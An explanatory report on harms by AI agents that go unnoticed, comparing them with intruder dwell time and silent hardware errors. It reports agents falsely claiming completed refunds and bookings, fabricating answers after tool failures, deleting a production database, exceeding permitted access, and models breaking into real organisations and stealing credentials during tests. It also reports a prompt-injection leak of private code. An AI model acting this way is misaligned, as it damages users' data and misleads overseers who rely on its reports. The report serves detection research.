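# Silent and Delayed-Detection Harms Caused by Software Agents

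## What makes a harm caused by a software agent silent?

A software agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over many steps, with little human input between them. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, keep records and handle passwords, and the agents sometimes do damage. How soon anyone notices the damage varies enormously. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, a software supplier to car-rental firms, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. By the next day the founder had posted a long account of the loss, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. If an agent instead alters one column of figures in a spreadsheet, the file still opens and the totals still add up, so months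 may pass before somebody checks the figures against the source documents.

### Agents, harnesses and transcripts

The model inside an agent cannot read or change a file or database directly. It acts by writing a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (read this file, run this query, send this message) and supplies the details. The harness is the software around the model that passes it instructions, runs its tool calls, returns the results and records what happened. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing "an agent" means testing the harness and the model together. Damage can likewise start in either one.

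A transcript is the stored record of one agent run, including its instructions, stated reasoning, tool calls and their results. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the surrounding systems after the run. For example, a flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying that the flight is booked when the airline's database holds no reservation. Whoever runs the harness usually has the transcript, but the people whose data the agent handled usually do not. This difference in access matters a good deal for who can discover a harm.

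### The timeline of a hidden harm

A harm caused by a software agent is silent if the people who could act on it notice no sign of it when it occurs. A harm can therefore be silent even if it is recorded in a log that nobody opens, or if it puzzles a customer who cannot correct the record and tells nobody.

Onset is the moment the harmful action takes effect. The first trace is the earliest entry in any record from which someone could have worked out what happened, whether or not anyone read it. Detection is when someone able to act recognises the harm, containment is when the damage stops spreading, and notice is when the people harmed hear about it. Time to detection is the interval from onset to detection. Security specialists measure a similar interval called dwell time, which is how long an intruder is in a system before the defenders find out.

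These points are easy to confuse, and an invented example shows why the differences matter. A wholesaler asks an agent to tidy its price list. On 3 March the agent saves a version in which one column of discounts has shifted down a row, and the harness records the edit in the transcript. The first wrong invoice goes out on 14 March. On 20 March the accounting program writes a warning about odd profit margins to a log that nobody checks. A customer complains on 2 May, and a clerk fixes that one invoice as a typing error. On 9 June an analyst finds the shifted column. The wholesaler restores the list two days later and writes to its customers on 30 June.

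| Clock starts | Clock stops | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Agent saves the wrong list (3 March) | Accounting program logs a warning (20 March) | 17 |
| Customer complains (2 May) | Analyst finds the shifted column (9 June) | 38 |
| First wrong invoice goes out (14 March) | Analyst finds the shifted column (9 June) | 87 |
| Agent saves the wrong list (3 March) | Analyst finds the shifted column (9 June) | 98 |
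| Agent saves the wrong list (3 March) | Customers hear of it (30 June) | 119 |

Someone could publish any of these figures as the time the firm took to notice, and the largest is seven times the smallest. Under the definitions above, the delay is 98 days. A firm that wanted to appear vigilant might report 17 because one of its systems did flag the problem, and a firm that dates an incident from the first complaint would report 38 without meaning to make itself look better. Published delays are therefore comparable only where their start and end points match.

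Real cases do not always pass through the points in order, either. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models, during tests of hacking skill that should have had no internet connection, had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) sets out, and the evidence was in the transcripts. The company began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a break-out by its own models. It halted all its cybersecurity evaluations that same day, identified the three incidents on 24 July and sent notice to the organisations on 27 July. Depending on the day in April, the earliest harm had gone undetected for somewhere between 85 and 114 days. (A later search of 481 million transcripts brought the number of incidents to four, according to The Next Web's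 *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.)

One of the incidents was partly contained long before Anthropic knew of any harm. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python code, and the registry's automated security systems removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run the package, and its hidden code had copied credentials from a security company's scanner. Removing the package didn't invalidate the stolen credentials, which the model used to get further into that company's infrastructure.

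### Three reasons for silence

A harm can be silent because the fault behind it raises no error. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) put four agents through 2,100 test runs in which they deliberately made tools fail. When a tool refused access with a permission error, the researchers graded 78.1% of runs as honest failures, while 15.3% ended in a wrong or unsupported answer that the agent stated as fact. The share of such fabricated answers rose to 38.3% when a tool returned only part of the data as if the call had succeeded. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table without raising an error that a log could record. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of 32,000, when the true figure was 48,750.

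Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first receives it and then bases its answer on it. In 91% of the runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once. Because the researchers planted the faults, their percentages measure how agents respond to bad results, not how often working systems produce them. Still, agents responded very differently to refusals and truncated results, and every agent in the study fabricated most often when a result was truncated.

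In other cases a signal exists but nobody reads it. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) analysed 22 silent failures in a personal-assistant agent system that Wu operates. One component could not find a registry file in any of the three places it checked, so it fell back to a mode without filtering. It logged the fallback, but nobody read the log line, and the component ran unfiltered for five days. Every unit test passed during that time because the tests assumed the same wrong file locations.

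An error message can also lose all its useful information before it reaches a person. On two consecutive days, Wu's evening digest failed with the words "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The cause was an exhausted usage quota at a model provider. The provider's response included this explanation, but three programs in succession each dropped part of it. Wu's evidence comes from a single system, and Wu and an AI collaborator classified the failures without independent annotators, so it is better for showing how signals go missing than for judging how often they do. Signals also went missing in the Anthropic incidents, at a much larger company. In all four runs against one of the organisations, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real, but the transcripts were left unexamined.

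An agent's own report may stop people from looking for a harm. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, uses the term "false success" for runs in which an agent claims to have finished a task but the database shows otherwise. Advani examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by models from eight families, of which 1,730 ended in failure. In 616 of the failures, or 35.6%, the agent closed by claiming to have completed an action, such as processing a refund, that had never happened. A company would file these conversations, about 6% of the total, as resolved.

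The rate depended heavily on the setting. False success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. Advani suggests that independent verification suppresses the problem, but notes that one such domain is not enough to establish the cause. The labels came from matching phrases in the closing messages, and human reviewers agreed with them in 91.5% of a sample of 200. On a second benchmark, of personal-app tasks, Advani instead used a status field that the agent fills in at the end. Among failed runs with an explicit status, the agent had entered "success" in 75.8%. That figure comes from older models and only from the agent designs that sometimes admit failure, so it is a poor guide to rates in current products.

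Wu calls errors "fail-plausible" when a model turns them into believable false content. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes the observer in such cases as receiving a counterfeit signal.

It is useful to distinguish the reasons because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Better log review would have helped Wu with the unread fallback line but not with the truncated sales table, which needed a new check, such as a row count. Catching a false claim of success requires a person or program to check the outcome without relying on the agent's account. The reasons can also combine, as when the agent with half the sales table had no error to report and then presented its total with full confidence.

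### Gray failure and differential observability

Engineers who run large computer systems met a version of this problem well before agents. Peng Huang and colleagues named it gray failure in 2017. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) summarises their definition as a partial failure with differential observability, meaning that the system appears healthy from some components but appears to have failed from others.

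*Gray failures*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, gives a numerical example. Three applications depend on one shared service, and their requests take 50, 53 and 56 milliseconds on average. The service monitors the overall average, which is 53, and triggers a repair if it passes 60. If the first application's requests slow to 70 milliseconds, they take 40% longer than before, which may be enough to make them time out. But the overall average rises only to just under 60, so the service doesn't trigger a repair. Both measurements are accurate, but the overall average combines the slow requests with the other two applications' normal ones, which obscures the problem.

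A failure can also leave the monitored activity unaffected. *Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes a cluster running ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers, in which clients could no longer write any data. The lead server kept exchanging heartbeats, the short periodic messages that show a machine is alive, and the failure detector checked only for heartbeats. Huang and colleagues built Panorama, which collects reports from components that run into errors when they make requests of a failing part. It detected all 15 real-world gray failures that they reproduced, each in under 7 seconds. Existing detectors caught only one, in 86 seconds.

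This remedy only partly carries over to agents. Panorama relies on a component hitting an error, which the component would ordinarily handle without reporting it. It would therefore suit cases where a signal exists but nobody reads it. But when an agent saves a plausible wrong number, every program that later reads the number gets a quick, well-formed reply, so there is no error to collect.

A harm can be silent to one party and obvious to another, so a statement that it stayed hidden for some number of days is incomplete unless it specifies from whom. Of the organisations that Claude models broke into, the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the activity, although Anthropic had held full transcripts of it all along. In other cases, the affected person is the one who can see the problem. In one of Wu's incidents, an agent wrote "task complete" notes into a file that the surrounding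 software treated as a control file. This inadvertently switched on a mode in which the model answered every message with only an acknowledgement code, which the software then removed before delivery. The user got no replies, which is hard to miss, yet every component was working as designed. Similarly, a customer waiting for a refund that an agent has falsely confirmed knows that no money has arrived, while the company's records show a closed case.

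### Four kinds of harm

The harm in the spreadsheet example is corrupted data. An agent silently corrupts data when it makes a wrong change to a document, record or program and presents it as correct work. Hardware engineers use "silent data corruption" for a different problem, in which a chip or disk produces or stores a wrong value without reporting an error. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) found that even the best models they tested corrupted about a quarter of a document's content, on average, over 20 successive edits.

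An agent can leak credentials or personal data during ordinary work by putting a password, an access key or a customer's details where outsiders can read them. The leak breaks nothing, so the owner may have no reason to look for it. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security firm Red Access found sensitive corporate data in about 5,000 of 380,000 publicly accessible items that people had built with AI coding tools.

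Exfiltration means moving data out of the place where it is allowed to be. An outsider can get an agent to do this through prompt injection, which means planting text that the agent reads and obeys as if its user had written it. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* describes a demonstration in which researchers hid plain-English commands in a public post on the code-sharing site GitHub, and an agent that read the post leaked the contents of private code repositories.

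Some rule breaches cause no visible damage and appear only in logs, as when an agent uses access it was told not to use and then finishes its task normally. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) count 188 cases of agents doing harm with no attacker involved, and they think categories that leave no trace are almost certainly undercounted. A breach of this kind does leave a trace, but only someone who has the log and a reason to open it will find it.

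## How long do intruders stay undetected in computer systems?

Security companies began measuring how long break-ins stay hidden well before anyone deployed agents. Mandiant, a Google-owned incident-response firm, has published figures since 2010 on the intrusions its investigators handle. According to its *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the median intrusion in 2025 went undetected for 14 days. For spies and for North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs under false identities, the median was 122 days. The longer figure is the better comparison for agents, because these intruders often worked through valid accounts and did not reveal their presence.

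### How investigators measure dwell time

Mandiant's investigators measure dwell time by counting the days from the first evidence of malicious activity, such as a login with a stolen password, to the day the victim learned of the intrusion. They then report the median for the year's cases.

Investigators usually know when an intrusion was detected, but they may have to partly guess when it began. SecurityWeek describes dwell time as starting at the "assumed initial intrusion". In cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives spies hidden access to a network, intruders stayed for 393 days on average, yet many organisations keep logs for only 90 days to save money. An investigator who arrives on day 393 may therefore find no trace of the break-in itself. Some intruders also erase login records and change the dates on files. If the earliest evidence is gone, the recorded dwell time is too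 short, which is most likely in the longest cases.

### Why the median fell

Mandiant's median has dropped enormously since 2011, although it rose slightly in 2025.

| Year | Median dwell time, all cases (days) | Median where the victim found the intrusion (days) | Share of cases the victim found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | not given | 6% |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 47% |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 62% |
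| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 47% |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 59% |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 37% |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 52% |

The median time intruders stayed undetected fell from 101 days in 2017 to 14 days in 2025, but this does not necessarily mean that defenders have become much better at finding them. The share of intrusions that victims found themselves has shown no steady trend since 2015, and it was lower in 2025 (52%) than in 2017 (62%).

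In the other 48% of cases in 2025, someone else told the victim. Outside bodies such as police forces and security companies did so in 34% of all cases, after a median of about 25 days. In the remaining 14%, the attackers chose to reveal themselves, usually in a ransom note, after a median of seven days.

Ransomware crews encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to unlock them, so they have to reveal themselves to collect the ransom. In 2025, 44% of the ransomware victims in Mandiant's caseload learned of the intrusion from the attacker. A thief who wants trade secrets has the opposite incentive and tries to stay hidden (Security Boulevard, *Mandiant Report*, 2022).

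A change in the mix of cases can lower the median time to detection even if no defender has become quicker. Suppose that investigators handle five intrusions in a year, which went undetected for 3, 10, 40, 120 and 300 days. The median is 40 days. The next year they handle five cases with the same durations, plus four ransomware attacks that each went undetected for five days, and the median drops to five days.

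Ransomware grew from 14% of Mandiant's cases in 2019 to 25% in 2020, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Attacker Dwell Time Drops to Just 24 Days*. In 2020, 78% of the ransomware cases were found within 30 days, compared with 44% of the others. At those rates, the extra ransomware would have raised the share of all cases found within 30 days by about 4 percentage points. The actual share rose by about 12 points, from 40.7% to 52.5%. By this rough estimate, the growth of ransomware explains perhaps a third of that year's improvement.

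Ransomware explains less of what happened afterwards. By 2025 it had fallen to 13% of cases, and about 78% of those again came to light within 30 days. Among all other cases, the share discovered within 30 days had climbed from 44% to 59%. Better detection is a plausible reason, and Mandiant (2022) states that organisations are detecting attacks faster. But attackers also revealed themselves in 10% of the cases without ransomware in 2025, since some criminals steal data and threaten to publish it without encrypting anything. Mandiant also handles different victims each year. Its figures are consistent with a real improvement in detection but can't show how large it was.

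### Intruders who stay quiet

A change in the mix of attackers can also raise the median time that intruders stay undetected. Espionage groups made up 8% of the attacker groups that Mandiant encountered in 2024 and 16% in 2025. Mandiant attributes most of the rise in the median, from 11 days to 14, to long-running espionage and North Korean IT workers.

The IT workers are unusual intruders because their employers give them access. They apply for jobs using false or stolen identities, and their pay helps fund the North Korean government. An employer that looks for stolen passwords or malicious software may find neither, because the worker logs in with an account the company issued. In several of Mandiant's cases, the worker went undetected for more than a year.

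Spies who break in often try to reach a similar position. The group behind the BRICKSTORM intrusions, which Mandiant suspects of links to China, put its software on network equipment that can't run standard detection tools. It then copied virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a shared server, and took passwords from the copies while they were switched off, so the security alerts on those machines never fired. Because the group used valid passwords, its activity looked like routine work by system administrators.

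About 12% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025 had lasted more than six months, and 6% had lasted more than a year. The median of 14 days does not reflect how long these intrusions lasted, since it would be the same if every one of them had lasted ten years.

### Why IBM's figure is so much longer

The other widely quoted measurement comes from IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach Report*. In the 2026 edition, organisations took a mean of 247 days to identify and contain a breach, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). That was six days longer than in the 2025 edition and the first increase after five years of improvement, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

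The 247 days consist of 183 days to identify the breach and 64 to contain it. Only the 183 days are comparable with dwell time, which ends at detection, and they are still about 13 times Mandiant's figure of 14 days.

Much of the difference comes from using a mean instead of a median. In the invented example above, the five intrusions in the first year had a median of 40 days but a mean of 95, because the 300-day case raised the mean. Long cases also raise the mean in Mandiant's data. Mandiant doesn't give an overall mean, but it publishes the share of cases in each of six ranges, from a week or less up to five years or more. If every case fell in the middle of its range, and those in the top range lasted exactly five years, the mean for 2025 would be about 115 days. More than half of those 115 days would come from the 5.8% of cases that lasted between one and five years.

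This is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that the two reports' findings differ less than their headlines do. The choice of cases probably accounts for some of the remaining difference. IBM counts a breach only if it compromised records, and the 2026 edition covers breaches of between 2,590 and 115,380 records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). Mandiant found no evidence of data theft in 60% of its 2025 cases. An intrusion that defenders stop on its second day, before any data is exposed, can therefore lower Mandiant's median but would not appear in IBM's sample.

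IBM also counts breaches with no attacker. In its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, human error caused 26% of breaches and IT failures caused 23%. Organisations took a mean of 162 days to identify breaches from insiders' errors and 167 days to identify those from system errors, compared with 181 days for all breaches that year, so these breaches don't explain the longer delays.

The methods also differ. Mandiant's investigators reconstruct a timeline from technical evidence, while IBM's 2025 report draws on 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations with people who knew about the breach, including chief executives and heads of finance. IBM acknowledges that some answers may be inaccurate.

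IBM and Mandiant agree closely on who finds breaches. In IBM's 2025 edition, the organisation's own security teams and tools identified 50% of breaches, well-meaning outsiders identified 31%, and attackers disclosed 19%. The time to detection differed little among these routes, with means of 172 days for internal teams, 190 for outsiders and 183 for attackers. Extortion does not always cut the hidden period short. Mandiant's median for attackers' announcements was seven days, but in IBM's sample they often came after months.

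### Who pays for the figures, and what they leave out

Both reports come from companies that sell security services and benefit when customers worry about slow detection. Mandiant produces *M-Trends* from its own investigations, and Google publishes it. According to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026), the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts the breach study, and IBM sponsors and analyses it.

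*M-Trends* covers only targeted attacks that Mandiant investigated, so it leaves out accidental leaks and victims who handled an intrusion themselves or hired another firm. IBM's report leaves out very small and very large breaches. IBM also warns that its sample is not scientific, which rules out calculating a margin of error, and that it probably leans towards organisations with more mature security programmes. If those organisations detect breaches sooner than most, the typical delay elsewhere is longer than the report suggests.

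Neither source can include an intrusion that nobody has found yet, a loss known as right truncation, which makes recorded delays look short.

### What carries over to agents

Agents have sometimes entered systems without permission, as in the tests that Anthropic reviewed in July 2026, and dwell time applies to those cases with little change. But an agent usually works through an account that its owner gave it, with permission to read and change the data it damages. When the wholesaler's agent shifts a column of discounts, there is no stolen password or malicious program to detect. There is also no date of entry, so the measurement has to start when the damage begins.

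This is why the 122-day median is a better guide than the 14-day one. Like the North Korean IT workers, the agent is using access that the organisation granted, and no ransom note will reveal the problem. An agent that deletes a production database is more like a ransomware crew, because the damage is obvious.

The comparison is still loose, because harm done by an agent could be easier or harder to detect than a spy's intrusion. Spies try to conceal what they do and sometimes destroy the evidence. An agent normally leaves a transcript, so someone who thinks to look could find the harm much sooner. But a spy who stays for four months has to keep logging in, moving around and copying files, which gives defenders repeated chances to notice. An agent can save a wrong figure in a second and never touch the file again, which leaves defenders only the error itself or the record of the edit to find.

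Outsiders may also be less likely to detect a software agent's mistake than an intrusion. Police forces and security companies track attackers across many victims, so they can warn one organisation based on what they learned at another. A mistake in one company's price list is not part of a campaign they could track. The outsider best placed to notice it is probably a customer, who may see only one wrong invoice.

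IBM's 162-day mean for insiders' errors is also useful because it concerns mistakes by people with legitimate access. The figure for malicious insiders was 194 days. These figures may be a fair starting point for an agent that exposes credentials or personal data. They are much less informative about an agent that corrupts a document, because IBM defines a breach as an event that puts confidential records at risk, which a wrong number does not do.

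How data leaves an organisation also matters. In IBM's 2026 edition, breaches in which attackers copied data onto removable media, such as USB sticks, took 258 days to identify and contain. Security Management explains that malware scans and checks on incoming traffic don't detect this copying. An agent that sends data out through an approved email or file-sharing tool could escape the same checks.

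To detect harm by an account with valid access, organisations need to monitor what the account does after it logs in. Security specialists call the accounts and keys that software uses "non-human identities". IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) warns that AI agents are increasing the number of these identities, often with elevated privileges, and that organisations can find them difficult to monitor. According to Baker Donelson, 46% of the organisations in the 2026 study secure the non-human identities in their AI workflows, and 36% of those monitor how the identities behave. Together, these figures imply that only about one organisation in six has monitoring that might catch an agent misusing access it was meant to have.

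## What has research on silent hardware errors found about detection?

Monitoring an agent's account can reveal that the agent opened the wrong folder, but not that a figure it saved is wrong. Hardware engineers know the second kind of error well, because processors and disks can silently corrupt data. In their studies, how long errors took to detect depended largely on how often and how thoroughly the engineers tested. But they usually knew what the right answer should be, and someone checking an agent's work often doesn't.

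### How a processor returns a wrong answer

Many processors store extra bits alongside data so that they can detect a changed bit. Arithmetic is harder to check. The most direct method is to build a circuit twice and compare the results, but Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that this at least doubles the circuit's area and energy use. Ordinary processors therefore contain many circuits with no such check. If one of them is defective, a program may receive a wrong number and keep running.

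A defect may affect only certain numbers. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues at Meta, 2022) gives the example of a processor that correctly multiplies 3 by 5 but returns 10 for 3 times 4. Some faults appear only at particular voltages or temperatures, and others develop with age. In one experiment, the engineers ran the same calculations on a device once a day, and it gave correct results for six months before it failed.

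In 2021, Meta described a faulty processor that left a database with missing rows, though no log recorded an error. A program that decompressed files for the database first calculated the size of each file. The processor computed 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0, when the answer is about 156, so the program sometimes got a size of zero for a file that had contents and skipped it as empty.

Every later program worked correctly on the files it received, so the first visible sign of the fault was missing data in a different part of the system. Meta's engineers can take months to trace such a loss to a processor. They can start only when somebody notices that data is missing, so those months are in addition to the time before detection.

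### How many faulty chips and disks engineers found

Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported similar faults in *Cores that don't count* (2021). They found a few faulty cores (the separate calculating units inside a processor) per several thousand machines. They didn't publish an exact rate, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (2023) that this may have been for business reasons.

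Wang and colleagues tested more than a million processors at Alibaba Cloud over 32 months, using 633 test programs, and the manufacturer confirmed each fault they reported. They found 3.61 faulty processors in every 10,000. About 90% of these failed a test before going into service. The rest failed in routine tests, which Alibaba runs every three months, and some had already passed several rounds.

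A passed test is weak evidence that a chip is sound. One of Alibaba's processors failed one test only if a more demanding test ran first and heated the chip. Another test produced errors on one processor only above 59°C, which is within the normal operating range. Engineers had run that test for days at lower temperatures without seeing any errors.

Google's more recent estimate, reported by Mitra and colleagues, is about 1,000 silently corrupting chips per million, compared with 361 per million at Alibaba. The two companies' findings also seem to differ on when faults are detected. On one of Google's server platforms, testing before deployment found only 12% of the defective machines.

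Part of this gap comes from what each company counted. Alibaba's figure includes only processors that failed a test, and Wang and colleagues know of faults that their tests missed. At Google, testing after deployment found another 29% of the defective machines, crashes and other suspicious events led engineers to 49%, and checks inside important software revealed the last 10%. If Google had counted only machines that failed tests, its 12% would have been 30%. Google's figure also leaves out tests done before the machines reached the data centre, and it covers all defective machines, including those that don't corrupt data silently. Still, the comparison shows that a company with only one method of finding faults can overrate that method, because the faults it misses aren't counted.

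Crashes can also lead engineers to a chip that corrupts data silently. Google's engineers look for machines whose crashes are concentrated on a single core. When they tested those cores, more than 70% corrupted data silently.

*An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack* (Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues, 2008) examined a different kind of protection, used for disks. It covered 1.53 million disks over 41 months. The storage systems kept a checksum, a short number calculated from the data, with each block. They recalculated the number each time they read the block, and a mismatch showed that something had gone wrong. The study found about 400,000 mismatches, all on 3,855 disks. Mismatches affected 0.86% of the cheaper "nearline" disks and 0.065% of the enterprise-class ones.

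Checking data only when a program reads it misses errors in data that no program reads. The systems therefore also ran a "scrub", which reads every block on a disk, about once every two weeks. Scrubs found 49% of the mismatches on nearline disks and 73% of those on enterprise disks. The systems found about 8% of the mismatches on nearline disks only while rebuilding a failed disk's contents from the remaining disks, when damage to those disks can cause data loss.

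The study doesn't report how long corrupted blocks went unnoticed. But regular scrubbing limits the delay to roughly the interval between scrubs for any error that a checksum can reveal, though the researchers couldn't confirm that every disk was scrubbed on schedule. An intruder, or a wrong spreadsheet figure that nobody has arranged to check, can go unnoticed indefinitely.

### Testing often or testing deeply

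Dixit and colleagues compared two ways of finding faulty processors at Meta. One tool, Fleetscanner, runs long tests on a machine while it is out of service for maintenance. The other, Ripple, runs very short tests alongside the machine's normal work.

| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a test | about a minute | about 0.04 seconds |
| Number of tests | 68 million in total | 2.5 billion a month |
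| Share of detected faults it could find | 93% | 77% |
| Time needed | five to six months | 15 days for most of them (70% of all detected faults) |
| Faults that only this tool found | 23% | 7% |

Suppose a fleet contains 100 faulty machines that these tools can detect. After 15 days, Ripple would have found about 70 of them. If Fleetscanner worked through the fleet at a steady pace, it would have found about eight, although it would eventually find more than Ripple.

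Neither tool could replace the other. Ripple's tests are too short to expose some defects, while a long test on an idle machine misses defects that appear only when a processor switches rapidly between tests and ordinary work. A company that relied on Ripple alone would detect most faults quickly but could miss almost a quarter of them indefinitely.

The percentages come from a large subset of defects in one family of processor faults, and Dixit and colleagues note that the split varies with the type of defect. The percentages also exclude faults that neither tool detected.

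### Silent errors in AI training

Google has also measured errors in the specialised chips it uses to train AI models. Mitra and colleagues added checks that covered 1% of the running time of thousands of training jobs. Chips known to be defective had a median rate of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days of checking. At that rate, if a chip's errors were evenly spaced, checks covering 1% of its running time would take about 12 years, on average, to catch one.

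Errors are more frequent in a large training run because it uses so many chips. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 graphics processors (GPUs), according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025). At Google's rate of 1,000 faulty chips per million, about 16 of those would be faulty. If each made an error every 45 days, the run would have an error roughly every three days. This is a rough estimate because it applies Google's rates to another company's chips and ignores the fact that testing would have removed some faulty ones.

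Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that some errors cause a visible jump in the measures engineers watch during training, while others look like harmless numerical noise. They built a detector that flags suspicious updates to the model so that the system can repeat the latest training step. The method worked on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

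Detectors of this kind are better at catching widespread damage. In *TrainSDC* (2026), researchers deliberately corrupted values during the training of a small Llama model. Their detector caught 43% of the faults that altered 10 values and 86% of those that altered 100,000. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps across two models.

When Alibaba's faulty processors miscalculated numbers in a common high-precision format, 99.9% of the wrong results were off by less than 0.02%. A check for implausible values would probably accept them. It is less clear whether GPUs err in the same way. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes the error patterns of data-centre GPUs as underexplored, and its own evidence comes from simulated faults.

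### The end-to-end argument

Testing the parts of a system can't guarantee that data passes through all of them intact. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) explained why in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, using the example of copying a file from one computer to another. The first computer reads the file from its disk and sends it over the network, and the second receives it and writes it to its own disk. The file could be damaged at any of these steps, including in either computer's memory.

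Saltzer and colleagues recommend checking the finished copy rather than strengthening every step, because even a perfectly reliable network would not prevent errors from a faulty disk. The second computer reads the file back from its disk, calculates a checksum and sends it to the first computer, which compares it with the checksum of the original. If the two differ, the computers try again. This comparison covers every step, including any the designers overlooked.

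They also describe a network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that verified a checksum each time data travelled between two gateways, the computers that connect one local network to another. The checksums didn't protect data while it was inside a gateway, but programmers assumed that they made the network reliable. One gateway began swapping a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and it corrupted parts of an operating system's source code as the files passed through it repeatedly. The owners had to find the damage by comparing the files with old listings.

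Checks along the way can still save time by catching errors early. If a network often loses data, a long file may otherwise need many attempts before a complete copy arrives. Saltzer and colleagues treat these checks as a question of performance, because the final check is needed either way.

Wang and colleagues warn that checksums can miss an error if a faulty processor produces a wrong value before the system calculates the checksum. The checksum then matches the wrong value, so every later comparison passes.

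### Where the checksum analogy fails

An agent's mistakes usually resemble this last case. A checksum of the wholesaler's price list, calculated after the agent shifted the discounts, would show only that the disk had stored the wrong discounts accurately. Comparing it with a checksum of the old list wouldn't help, because the wholesaler asked for changes and the two would differ even if the agent had made them correctly. Checksums also couldn't identify the damage that Laban and colleagues measured in documents edited by AI models.

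Tidying the list shouldn't change any product's discount, so the wholesaler could find the shift by comparing each product's discount in the old and new lists. Counting the rows wouldn't reveal it, and checking the column's total might not either. How much an original helps depends on the task. When an agent reformats a table, most of the content should stay the same. But when it writes a summary or a new program, there may be no earlier version to compare, and someone has to judge the result against the sources or the purpose of the work.

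Repeating the work also reveals less about an agent's errors than about a processor's. Sound processors should give the same answer to the same calculation, so a disagreement reveals a fault. But an agent run twice can produce different summaries that are both acceptable, or make the same mistake both times.

Saltzer and colleagues argue that a receipt for a delivered message is of little use, because the sender wants to know whether the receiving program acted on it, and needs a reply from that program confirming that it did. In the failed customer-service runs that Advani examined, however, agents often gave this confirmation falsely. Similarly, one disk model in the study by Bairavasundaram and colleagues sometimes reported that it had saved data when it had not. Moors, in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, adds that trust matters in deciding where to place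 a function, which is a reason not to leave the final check to the agent that did the work.

The hardware figures also differ slightly from time to detection as defined here. With Ripple, Meta took 15 days to find most of the faulty processors that the tool could detect. That doesn't include the time needed to find the wrong values those processors had already produced, which can remain in databases after engineers remove the chips. Similarly, the wholesaler might learn from a test that its agent tends to shift columns, but somebody would still have to work out which existing price lists were wrong.

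## How do agents corrupt documents and data without anyone noticing?

When an agent edits a document, there is usually no correct version to compare the result with. In April 2026, Laban and colleagues at Microsoft avoided this problem by asking AI models to make an edit and then reverse it, so any difference from the original was damage. Over 20 such steps, the three strongest models they tested lost between 19% and 29% of the content. Strong models mostly altered content instead of deleting it, so a damaged document could keep its original length.

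Agents also corrupt data in ways this test doesn't cover. They can lose track of work they have already done, or pass on a wrong number from a service that reported no error.

### An edit and its inverse

The test, called DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounting ledgers, recipes, music notation and Python code. In one accounting task, Laban and colleagues asked a model to split the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit, into separate files by type of expense. Then, in a new session with no record of the first, they asked it to merge those files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original.

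An edit followed by its inverse is a round trip. Each run consists of ten round trips, or 20 interactions, and each round trip starts from the document that the previous one produced, so damage carries forward. The score after *k* interactions is

RS@*k* = sim(*s*, *ŝ*)

where *s* is the original document, *ŝ* is the version the model returns after *k*/2 round trips, and sim is a measure of similarity from 0 to 1. Laban and colleagues report the scores as percentages, so an RS@20 of 80.9 means that the model lost about 19% of the content.

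Each domain has its own similarity program, because general methods of comparing texts often fail to distinguish harmless changes from serious ones. The recipe program splits each recipe into ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Writing 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g does.

A model could score well without editing by returning the document unchanged both times. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had another model classify 12,409 steps. It judged that 93.8% of them attempted all or part of the edit. About one step in six attempted only part of it. Partial edits are probably easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high.

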